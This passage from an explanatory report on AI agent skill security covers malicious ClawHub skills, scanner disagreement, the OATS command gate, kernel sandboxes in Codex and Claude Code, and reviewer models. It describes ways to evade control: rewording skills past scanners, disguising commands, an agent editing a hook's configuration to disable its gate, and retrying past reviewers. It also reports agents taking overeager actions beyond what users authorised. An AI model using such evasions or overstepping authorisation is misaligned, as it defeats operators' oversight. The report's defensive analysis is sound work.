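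The study's proposed defences for skills are to review their contents, sign the packages, and label text in the model's context by its origin. Only a review would have stopped `yahoofinance` before anyone installed it. A signature proves that a package hasn't changed since its publisher or registry signed it, but that doesn't help when the original is malicious. Labels might make a model more suspicious of a stranger's setup instructions, and OpenClaw already labels messages that one agent session sends to another. But a label works only if the model acts on it, so labelling is a form of prevention rather than containment.

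### The registry's response

ClawHub began scanning skills in February 2026. Under the arrangement OpenClaw announced with VirusTotal, ClawHub would automatically approve skills that VirusTotal's Code Insight judged benign, put warnings on suspicious ones, and block downloads of malicious ones. VirusTotal would also rescan every active skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in ordinary language wouldn't trigger a virus signature.

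The results were mixed. Unit 42 examined the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two of them, published in mid-May, reused the fake-component trick with a new server and different malware. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. This is disappointing, since the trick had been public for three months and hundreds of skills had used it.

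Another of the five skills posed as a financial adviser and needed no malware. It fetched a list of products from its publisher's site and told the agent always to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. An exec policy might have checked the download, but the harm came from the operator following the advice. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases don't give a miss rate, but they show that the scans missed even familiar attacks.

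ClawHub now uses a language model, ClawScan, to weigh the results of three scanners:

- VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware and files or sites with a bad reputation.
- OpenClaw's static analysis searches the text and code for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed checks with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive access and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour.

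ClawScan also considers the skill's origin and moderation history before it gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main question is whether a skill's contents and requested powers match what users would reasonably expect. Static findings and SkillSpector's warnings can't block a skill by themselves.

ClawHub can hide or quarantine a release it considers dangerous, and OpenClaw says its installer should refuse any release marked malicious and quarantined. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* adds that moderators can lift a hold placed by mistake. Quarantine is the strongest part of the response because it doesn't depend on the operator reading a warning. But it applies only to installations through ClawHub, and Trend Micro found copies of the malicious skills on other skill sites and on GitHub.

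### Three scanners that rarely agree

In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared the three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, the latest public ones on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner rated 35,600 skills suspicious or malicious. For 81.9% of those, only one scanner did, and all three did for 468.

For each pair of scanners, they divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged:

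$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

| Pair | Flagged by both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% |

The overlap is low partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than static analysis did. It flagged 32,856, almost half the registry, while static analysis flagged 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434 of those, the overlap would have been only 13.5%, and it flagged 79% of them. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. The headline figures therefore reflect how often SkillSpector raises a warning as much as they reflect disagreement between scanners.

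VirusTotal and static analysis make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They agreed on 586, compared with about 343 expected by chance. The disagreement is still real, and Koc and colleagues reasonably attribute it to the scanners examining different things.

ClawScan rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of these and SkillSpector only 7%. Fifty had not been flagged by any scanner, so ClawScan must have relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin. SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, but also a third of those it rated clean, often because a legitimate skill needed broad access. A registry that blocked everything SkillSpector flagged would lose thousands of useful skills and still miss most of the ones ClawScan rated malicious.

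None of this measures accuracy, because the verdicts come from a language model that has already seen the scanners' results, and the researchers haven't released human labels to check them against. ClawScan also has to judge text written by the person it may need to block. Taneja and Weber cite experiments in which rewording a skill let it evade scanners in 36.5% to 100% of cases. They also note that nobody has published what share of the harmful skills in this collection the scanners catch, so an operator can't tell from a clean verdict how likely the next required component is to be genuine.

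## A command gate tested on real skills: the OATS study

An operator who knew for certain that a skill wasn't malicious might still not want an agent to follow it. Many honest companies distribute software through an installation command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. A two-person startup may let an agent run that command unattended, while a bank may forbid it whoever the publisher is. Permission depends on the action, the machine and the operator's own rules, so a registry scan, which examines only the skill, can't determine it.

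In September 2026, Taneja and Weber built a study around this distinction. It tests OATS (Open Agent Trust System), a gate that checks each action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. Both researchers work for Pheo, which develops and sells OATS, and they tested no competing gate. They are unusually open about their mistakes, though, and list nine defects they found in their own tools during the study.

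### From a command to a class of consequence

At the centre of OATS is a fixed function, the resolver, which assigns every command to one of 33 classes of consequence. The classes include ordinary shell commands, running code from the internet, reading credentials, destructive commands, several kinds of file changes, and deployments. Each class has a severity rank, and a command that matches several classes gets the most severe. If $C$ is the set of classes and $\pi_k(c)$ means that command $c$ matches class $k$, the resolver is

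$$\rho(c)=\begin{cases}\max\{k\in C:\pi_k(c)\} & \text{if } c \text{ matches at least one class}\\ \text{ordinary shell command} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the maximum is by severity. The second line gives a class to commands that match nothing. An early version lacked it and let such commands through unclassified.

The resolver reads only the text of the command, not the skill's documentation, so the rewording that got skills past registry scanners has no effect on it. It uses no language model, and an auditor can repeat the decision later and get the same class. The whole check takes about 68 milliseconds, fast enough to run before every action.

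OATS then checks a ledger that keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and class, such as documentation changes in one repository. OATS allows the action, holds it for a person to approve, or blocks it. After enough approvals in a row, actions in most classes can run unattended. Actions in the 13 most severe classes, which include remote code, credential access and destructive commands, can never run unattended. According to Pheo's product page, a new installation observes actions but blocks nothing until the operator turns protection on.

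Grouping commands by their consequences suits an operator's policy much better than listing program names. But OATS, like OpenClaw's allowlist, still works from the text of a command, so it will most likely class the PDF skill's script as an ordinary shell command, whatever the code inside does.

### Clean skills that call for a decision

To see how often checking for malice and checking for permission give different results, Taneja and Weber ran the resolver over the code blocks in 66,192 ClawHub skills, using the public dataset behind the study by Koc and colleagues. All three scanners and ClawScan had rated 29,257 of the skills clean. Of these, 705 (2.4%) instructed the agent to do something in one of the classes that OATS never lets run unattended. In 658 of the 705, the action was downloading code and running it.

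One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705 skills because it repeats a single installer line across its whole catalogue. The other 199 come from 134 publishers. Although 705 is a fair count of packages, the total of 135 publishers better shows how common the practice is.

The researchers checked 100 of the 705 by hand and judged 92 to be correct detections. They found no sign of malice in the 92, most of which were ordinary installers. This makes it less likely that the skills are malware the scanners missed. But the check had only one rater, who was judging the company's own product, and reading documentation is a poor way to catch a competent attacker.

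The claim that many operators prohibit these actions is also an inference. Taneja and Weber didn't survey any operators. They relied on two security standards, one from the Center for Internet Security that calls for blocking unauthorised scripts, and one from the US standards agency NIST that requires a policy on software installed by users. An operator who had reviewed an installer and authorised it might comply with both. The 705 are therefore best understood as clean skills that require a decision from the operator. The true number could be higher, since the count ignores instructions written in prose. (Pheo's product page still shows an older count of 822.)

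### What the agent ran

Taneja and Weber also measured how closely an agent keeps to a skill's documentation. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 follow real skills inside disposable containers. It issued 144 commands while following 39 skills, and only two appeared word for word in the documentation. Fifty of the 144 commands (34.7%) had a class of consequence that appeared in none of the skill's code blocks.

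This last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because all 50 were ordinary shell commands and the agent never turned a documented step into something more severe than the document contained. The 50 came from only 14 skills, in a sample limited to skills whose code blocks contained something more specific than ordinary commands. The experiment shows that a reviewer can't predict an agent's commands from the document, but it doesn't show that document reviews miss dangerous ones. Document reviews can also overstate risk. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that a contradiction in a skill's files may never affect what the agent does.

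In a separate live test, the researchers chose 54 clean skills, each from a different publisher, that document an action OATS never lets run unattended. They asked the agent to install each skill and confirm that it worked, within four turns. The agent issued commands for 53 of the skills and attempted such an action in 23. The gate held or blocked all 23. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of skills with an attempt runs from 30% to 58%, and the gate's true success rate on similar cases could be as low as 85%.

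A perfect score was also easier to get than it looks, because a gate that stopped everything would have scored 23 out of 23 too. OATS interrupted the agent 170 times during the test, and 145 of those interruptions were for ordinary shell commands that had no record of approvals yet. The more informative results are that 49 of 50 randomly chosen holds had the right class, and that an operator who let ordinary shell commands run unattended would have faced only 25 interruptions, about one for every two skills, which many people could accept.

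The rate of attempts depends heavily on the set-up. An earlier version of the test found attempts in only 4 of 54 skills, probably because the agent had no working environment and spent its turns discovering this. The container may also have caused some attempts, since an agent may download code instead when its usual installer doesn't work there.

One trial shows the advantage of judging an agent's actions instead of the skill's text. The agent first tried an ordinary installation, which OATS held for review. When the agent tried the same installation from a third party's copy of the package source, OATS blocked it as remote code, even though the skill's text hadn't changed.

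### Rewritten commands and an unprotected gate

None of these skills was trying to defeat OATS. Taneja and Weber assume an agent that turns honest documentation into commands, and they exclude an attacker who knows how the resolver works. To test OATS outside this assumption, they took commands whose class was clear and wrote 59 variants with the same effect. OATS gave the variants the right class, or a more severe one, 52% of the time, counting each of the eight rewriting techniques equally. Counting each variant equally gives 75%, because the techniques that OATS handles well had more variants. The researchers use the lower figure as their headline result. Neither figure can be used to predict how often an attack would fail, because an attacker would pick a technique that works.

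If a disguised command matches no dangerous class, OATS treats it as an ordinary shell command. It needs approval while the operator still reviews that class, but runs without approval once the class has qualified to run unattended. Operators will most want to stop reviewing this class, even though it includes every command the resolver doesn't recognise.

The agent could also disable or bypass the gate. OATS runs as a hook, a small program that the agent's own software calls before each action. An agent with shell access could edit the configuration that installs the hook, or use a tool that the hook doesn't cover. OATS signs its ledger entries so that an operator can detect altered records, but this doesn't keep the gate running. Taneja and Weber accept that OATS only partly meets Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. They say a full solution needs the operating system to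 keep the policy out of the agent's reach. OATS also does poorly on Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the check completely, because its matching rules are proprietary and outsiders can only rerun it, not inspect it.

### What a monitor of actions can enforce

Some of these limits are specific to OATS, while others apply to any gate of its kind. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a step that would break the policy. Such a mechanism's decisions can depend only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

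Let $\sigma$ be one execution, meaning a sequence of steps, and let $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that the execution is acceptable. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each execution separately. A set of executions $\Pi$ satisfies the policy exactly when every execution in it is acceptable, $\forall\sigma\in\Pi:\hat P(\sigma)$.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If the steps $\tau$ break the policy, so does every continuation, $\neg\hat P(\tau)\Rightarrow\forall\sigma:\neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$.
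- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, $\neg\hat P(\sigma)\Rightarrow\exists i:\neg\hat P(\sigma[..i])$, where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. The rules OATS is built to apply are safety properties, and so is "The agent never reads a credential file without approval." "The agent eventually finishes the job" is not a safety property, because any unfinished execution might still finish.

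A rule that an agent's messages must reveal nothing about a confidential file doesn't meet the condition that each execution be judged separately. Suppose the agent reads the file and then proposes Tuesday for a meeting. Whether "Tuesday" reveals anything depends on what the agent would have proposed if the file's contents had been different, and the monitor can observe only the one execution. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after the agent reads the file, but that also blocks harmless messages. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies Schneider's result to agent guardrails and finds that they can't enforce limits on an action's purpose when checking the purpose requires comparing executions.

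OATS can't enforce a policy such as "no sending after reading a file," because its resolver checks each command separately and its ledger records approvals but not what the agent has read. Schneider gives this policy as an example of an enforceable one, and a monitor would only need to record whether a read has happened to enforce it.

Other monitors do have this kind of memory. *Tether* (2026) describes one that traces a command's calls to the operating system and tracks which files contain sensitive data. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and then repeats the identical upload command. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, whereas OATS would give both the same class. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) takes a similar approach to an agent's whole sequence of tool calls,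 blocking the first call that permanently breaks a rule.

Memory alone isn't enough, however. Schneider warns that a rule about sending works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a program can send something, and an agent with a shell has many ways to do so. Anderson's requirements also apply, and letting an agent edit the hook's configuration violates them, however good the resolver is.

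Some harm involves no forbidden step, as with the fake finance skill. Taneja and Weber also describe a skill that has far more access to private data than its purpose requires, though no single action looks excessive. A registry scanner such as SkillSpector is more likely to detect this.

### How many clean runs justify trust

A gate that requires approval for everything will cause the prompt fatigue that drove OpenClaw's users to the no-prompt mode, so it needs a rule for when to stop prompting. By default, OATS stops after ten approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber argue that ten is far too few and propose deriving the number from the failure rate an operator will tolerate.

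Suppose that each action has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being one the operator should reject, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

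For ten runs this gives $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 25.9%. Ten clean runs therefore can't rule out an agent that fails about a quarter of the time, though this doesn't mean that the next action has a 26% chance of being bad. To get the bound down to 1%, an operator needs $n\ge\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99\approx 298.1$, so 299 clean runs. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons an approximation for operations that have had no complications so far: $3/n$, for $n$ above 30.

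In OATS, a rejection resets the count to zero, so reaching a target of $n$ can take many more than $n$ decisions. With $p=1-\varepsilon$, it takes $(1-p^n)/((1-p)p^n)$ decisions on average.

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Average decisions to get there, for an agent exactly at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 73 |
| 29 | 10% | 202 |
| 59 | 5% | 392 |
| 149 | 2% | 965 |
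| 299 | 1% | 1,919 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 3,807 |

Taneja and Weber use the last column to measure how much review the rule requires, and they concede that it is too much for rare actions. The column also shows a flaw in the rule. The 95% bound is valid for one fixed series of runs, but resetting the count gives the agent as many new attempts as it needs. An agent that fails 5% of the time will reach 59 clean runs in a row after 392 decisions on average, and OATS will then let it run unattended. A rule that counted earlier rejections would be much harder to pass by luck.

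The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an agent that repeats the same job tends to repeat its successes and its mistakes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. The record also depends on the reviewer, since someone who approves every prompt without reading it will give any agent a perfect score.

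Even when a 1% bound on the failure rate is sound, an agent that fails at exactly that rate has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 299 unattended actions. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of a program, a period without failures gives only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of them. OATS is right to exclude the most severe classes from this scheme, because some damage, such as a deleted database, can't be undone, however long the agent's clean record.

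### When the skill changes

The formula multiplies $1-\varepsilon$ by itself $n$ times, so it needs the same $\varepsilon$ in every run. An update to a skill can replace its instructions or its scripts, and then the runs before and after the update come from two different things. If the old version fails at rate $\varepsilon_1$ and the new one at rate $\varepsilon_2$, the probability of $m$ clean runs before the update and $n-m$ after it is

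$$(1-\varepsilon_1)^m(1-\varepsilon_2)^{n-m}$$

The first $m$ runs provide no information about $\varepsilon_2$ unless the operator has reason to think the two rates are related. Suppose a skill has 299 clean runs, 280 of them from before an update. The full record seems to justify a bound of 1%, but the new version had no bound immediately after the update, and its 19 runs since then justify only 14.6%.

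Safety engineers faced this problem long before agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) concludes that engineers should usually treat a component as a different one after its bugs are fixed.

A change of environment can invalidate a record too. Schäbe and Braband use the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket accelerated faster sideways, the software couldn't handle the resulting values, and the first flight failed. A skill with a flawless record on tax forms may also fail on a different kind of document or under a new model. If the publisher is malicious, operators can't rely on the assumption of a constant rate, because the publisher can wait until they trust the skill and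 then change it.

OATS's ledger records approvals by resource and class, but not by skill or version, so an updated or entirely new skill inherits the trust that other skills have earned on the same resource. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that a modified skill is a new artifact and must be verified again before the next session. OATS could apply the same principle by adding the skill's version to each ledger entry and starting a new count of approvals after every update.

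This would add little work for most skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the software-engineering skills it examined on ClawHub never changed after their first release, although 12 had more than 20 versions and one had 72. A skill that changes that often might never complete 299 runs between updates, so the operator would have to keep reviewing it or accept a higher failure rate. Version numbers also don't reflect changes in anything a skill downloads while it runs.

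## Codex and Claude Code: sandboxes enforced by the operating system

OATS and OpenClaw's allowlist both check a command's text before it runs. The coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, can also limit what a command does while it is running. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files, the network and other processes, enforces these limits. They apply to the PDF skill's script as well as the command that starts it.

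### How the kernel limits a process

To open a file or contact a server, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. A sandbox attaches limits to a process before the untrusted code starts, and the kernel applies them to that process's requests. Any program the process starts has the same limits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, this includes tools such as Git, package managers and test runners when Codex launches them.

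The wording of a command makes no difference to a sandbox enforced by the operating system. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a research sandbox for code that agents run, explains that matching a program's name can't contain hostile code because the code can rename the program or include its own version of it. A renamed program still has to make a system call to open a password file, and the kernel blocks that call.

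Each operating system has its own mechanisms:

- **Bubblewrap**, on Linux, starts a program in separate namespaces, which are private views of the machine's resources. The program may see the whole disk with everything outside the project marked read-only, and its view of the network may have no connection to the outside.
- **Landlock**, also on Linux, limits which folders a process can read or change. Newer versions also limit the network ports it can use.
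- **Seccomp**, the third Linux mechanism, blocks whole kinds of system call. It is poorly suited to rules about particular files, because a file's path sits in the program's own memory, where the program could change it after the check.
- **Seatbelt**, on macOS, compares a process's operations with a profile of what it may do.
- **Restricted tokens**, on Windows, reduce the rights that a process gets from its user's account.

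On Windows, every process has a token that lists the identities it acts under. In its first Windows prototype, OpenAI gave the sandbox its own identity and used a write-restricted token. With this token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and the sandbox's identity have permission, so the process can change only the folders that Codex has opened to it. The strongest current version can also run commands under separate accounts with few privileges and add firewall rules.

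On Linux, Codex combines Bubblewrap with seccomp and falls back to Landlock on systems where that combination doesn't work. Claude Code uses Bubblewrap and an optional seccomp filter. Both use Seatbelt on macOS. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so Windows users who want one have to run it inside WSL2, a Linux environment that Windows provides.

Kernel limits meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor clearly better than OpenClaw's allowlist and OATS's hook do, because the confined process can't remove the limits on itself or open a file without going through the kernel. The kernel's size is still a problem, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock is meant to handle.

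### Why some agents have no sandbox

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, including the main coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Nine of the eleven support skills in the SKILL.md format, but their safeguards vary widely. Codex has the most extensive set, with command rules, a reviewing model and sandboxes for three operating systems. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, is at the other extreme and limits only the cost and the number of steps.

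Mini-SWE-Agent still scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size on SWE-bench Verified, a standard software-repair test. Such a test gives developers no reason to add a sandbox because it counts only successful repairs, not what else the agent could have damaged.

Other developers leave out a sandbox because they rely on the user. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* describes Aider, an open-source coding agent that restricts neither file writes nor network access. Aider's developers expect the user to review each edit and undo mistakes, and they assume the model may be wrong but isn't trying to steal anything. They recommend a container for sensitive work. Relying on the user is defensible when someone edits code with an agent step by step. It would protect poorly against skills written by strangers, because a skill's author may be trying to steal data even if the model isn't.

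Speed is a weaker reason than it may seem. Wang and Zheng give typical startup times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container without administrator rights, 30 for Bubblewrap and similar tools, and 6 for Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so users would notice the container's delay but probably not the shorter ones.

Upkeep is a better reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, for example, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database software can't connect even to a permitted server. The usual remedy is to let the tool run outside the sandbox with the operator's full access, so each exception weakens containment a little.

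In return, the operator gets far fewer interruptions, because the agent can run sandboxed commands without asking. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. The figure measures convenience rather than harm prevented, but the reduction still matters for security, given how OpenClaw's users responded to constant prompts.

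### Defaults for files and the network

Codex runs local work in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, while Claude Code's operators have to turn its sandbox on.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off |
| Reading, once the sandbox is on | Most of the disk | Most of the disk |
| Writing | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, and any the operator adds |
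| Network | Off | No sites at first; each new one needs approval |
| If the sandbox can't do its job | Codex refuses the command | The command runs without a sandbox |

The last row shows the most worrying difference. An operator can turn on Claude Code's sandbox on a machine that lacks a required component and get no confinement. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and organisations that depend on the sandbox should use it.

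If an operator turns on network access in Codex without also setting destination rules, commands can reach any server. For folders without version control, a system that records earlier versions of files, Codex recommends read-only access, presumably because a bad edit would be harder to undo.

By default, both products let confined commands read far more than most tasks need. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default includes files containing passwords and access keys, and Claude Code has no built-in list of such files to block. Operators can block access to individual files or to everything outside the working folders. In Codex, they can define a permission profile, which is a named set of file and network rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a profile that blocks access to the whole disk, then reopens the project and the few system folders that common tools require. This profile is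 close to least privilege, but the operator has to set it up.

Both products keep some files in the writable project folder read-only. Claude Code protects its own settings, its skills and hooks, and the files a shell runs when it starts. Without this protection, a skill's script could grant itself more access in the next command, or rewrite another skill that the operator trusts. The operator can't exempt individual files. Codex protects its configuration folder and all of `.git`, where Git keeps a project's history. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that could affect later commands, so the agent can still save new versions.

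### What the sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules instead, so the file-reading tool may still open a folder that an operator has forbidden the sandbox to read. The sandbox's list of permitted sites doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages.

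This matters for skills because a skill can cause an action in two ways. Its script runs as a shell command, so the kernel limits what it can do. Its instructions can also lead the agent to use a built-in tool, to which those limits don't apply. An operator who restricts the script may therefore not have restricted what the agent does with built-in tools.

MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, also run outside Claude Code's sandbox when they are on the operator's machine. Hooks like the one that runs OATS run outside it too. Codex's permission profiles likewise don't cover MCP servers, app connections or browser control. To isolate everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program.

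### Commands that need to leave

Some commands can't work inside the sandbox, such as a package manager that needs the network. Codex requires approval for these commands unless a rule already covers them.

OpenAI's *Rules* describes Codex's exec policy, which mainly controls what commands can run outside the sandbox. A rule lists the first words of a command and one of three decisions: with `allow`, Codex runs the command outside the sandbox without asking; with `prompt`, it asks each time; and with `forbidden`, it blocks the command. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

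Codex also has to handle chained commands, which caused problems for OpenClaw. If a chain contains only plain words and simple connectors, Codex splits it and checks each command separately, so a forbidden command can't get through by being chained to a permitted one. If the chain uses variables, wildcards, nested commands or other advanced features, Codex checks the whole chain as one call to the shell, so a rule for one of the programs inside won't match.

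Claude Code has a similar list, `excludedCommands`, for commands that should run outside its sandbox. A chain of commands runs outside only if every command in it matches the list, and a nested command or a redirection to a file keeps the whole chain inside.

Both designs use the text check much more safely than OpenClaw's allowlist does. If Codex or Claude Code fails to match a command to an exception, the command stays in the sandbox, whereas a dangerous command that OpenClaw fails to recognise may run with the operator's full access. Failing to match a command is therefore fairly harmless in Codex and Claude Code, but a parsing mistake still matters if it lets the wrong command out of the sandbox.

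Broad exceptions undo this advantage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule lets any Python script run outside the sandbox, including one from a skill. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex session with no sandbox and no approvals.

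When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode a person decides, but if one of the operator's general permission rules allows the command, it runs again without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and that rules for interpreters such as Python were common. Operators can prevent commands from running again outside the sandbox with what Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode.

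### A reviewing model in place of a person

Both companies now offer a model that answers some approval prompts. They put it in different places and give it different information.

Codex's Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox. A separate Codex agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects. Routine actions inside the sandbox get no review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the numbers with 10,000 actions from internal use:

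| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer cut the number of prompts the user faced from 720 to three, which is the basis for the company's figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops. The sandbox had already removed the need to ask the user about the other 9,280 actions.

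Claude Code's auto mode reviews a wider range of actions. It allows file edits within the project and tools that can't change anything, and sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the action at length only if the first stage would block it. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026.

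The two reviewers differ most in what they read. OpenAI's reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, according to *Auto-review*. Anthropic's classifier gets only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool outputs because hostile instructions usually arrive in them.

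When an agent reads a SKILL.md file with a tool, the file's text is a tool output. A malicious skill's text could therefore reach OpenAI's reviewer, while Anthropic's would receive only the action that the skill led to. This makes Anthropic's reviewer harder to manipulate, but it also has less information, so it can't determine whether the agent took a file name from a reliable source or made it up. The PDF skill's script poses the same problem for it as for a human reviewer. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to consider code that the agent wrote during the session, but the skill's author wrote this script.

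Neither product lets an agent keep asking indefinitely. Both stop it after three refusals in a row, and also after a larger total (20 in a Claude Code session, or 10 among the last 50 reviews in Codex). Suppose a reviewer misses a harmful action with probability $m$, independently each time. An agent that tries $k$ times gets at least one through with probability

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

For $m=0.17$ and three tries, this is about 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer tends to give similar actions the same answer. Still, the miss rate for a single action clearly understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

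### How often the reviewers are wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several miss rates, meaning the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer approved. An action is "overeager" when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, main attack types | 0.7% |
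| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Dangerous commands planted in 1,053 coding sessions | 11% |

These tests are too different to rank the products. The 0.7% miss rate depends on which attacks count. It rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they thought many of the extra misses weren't serious. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate on similar actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

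False alarms are rare. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests it received, or about 0.07% of all actions, since most actions never reached it. OpenAI's comparison used requests that people had approved, and people sometimes approve unsafe ones.

Anthropic's largest experiment measured how often people reject dangerous commands. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

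This is strong evidence that routine prompts are a poor safeguard. It probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems.

An independent stress test of auto mode gave a much worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers built 128 scenarios around tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that should have needed approval and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the actions that needed approval never reached the classifier, and it missed 70.3% of those that did.

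This is probably because the scenarios focused on unclear authorisation, which Anthropic had already identified as its classifier's main weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to clean up some work may not have thought about deletion. Skills could make this worse because they turn short requests into long series of steps that the user never described.

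Prompt injection tests also need careful reading, because a low success rate may reflect the model's own resistance rather than the reviewer's effect. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted most attacks and left the reviewer almost nothing to block. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without Auto-review was 19.03%, so the reviewer was associated with a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

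Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review, and don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, prefers sandboxes because their limits on files and network connections don't depend on a model's judgement. He also points out that auto mode's default exceptions let an agent install packages that a project lists, so they don't protect against a listed package that has turned malicious.

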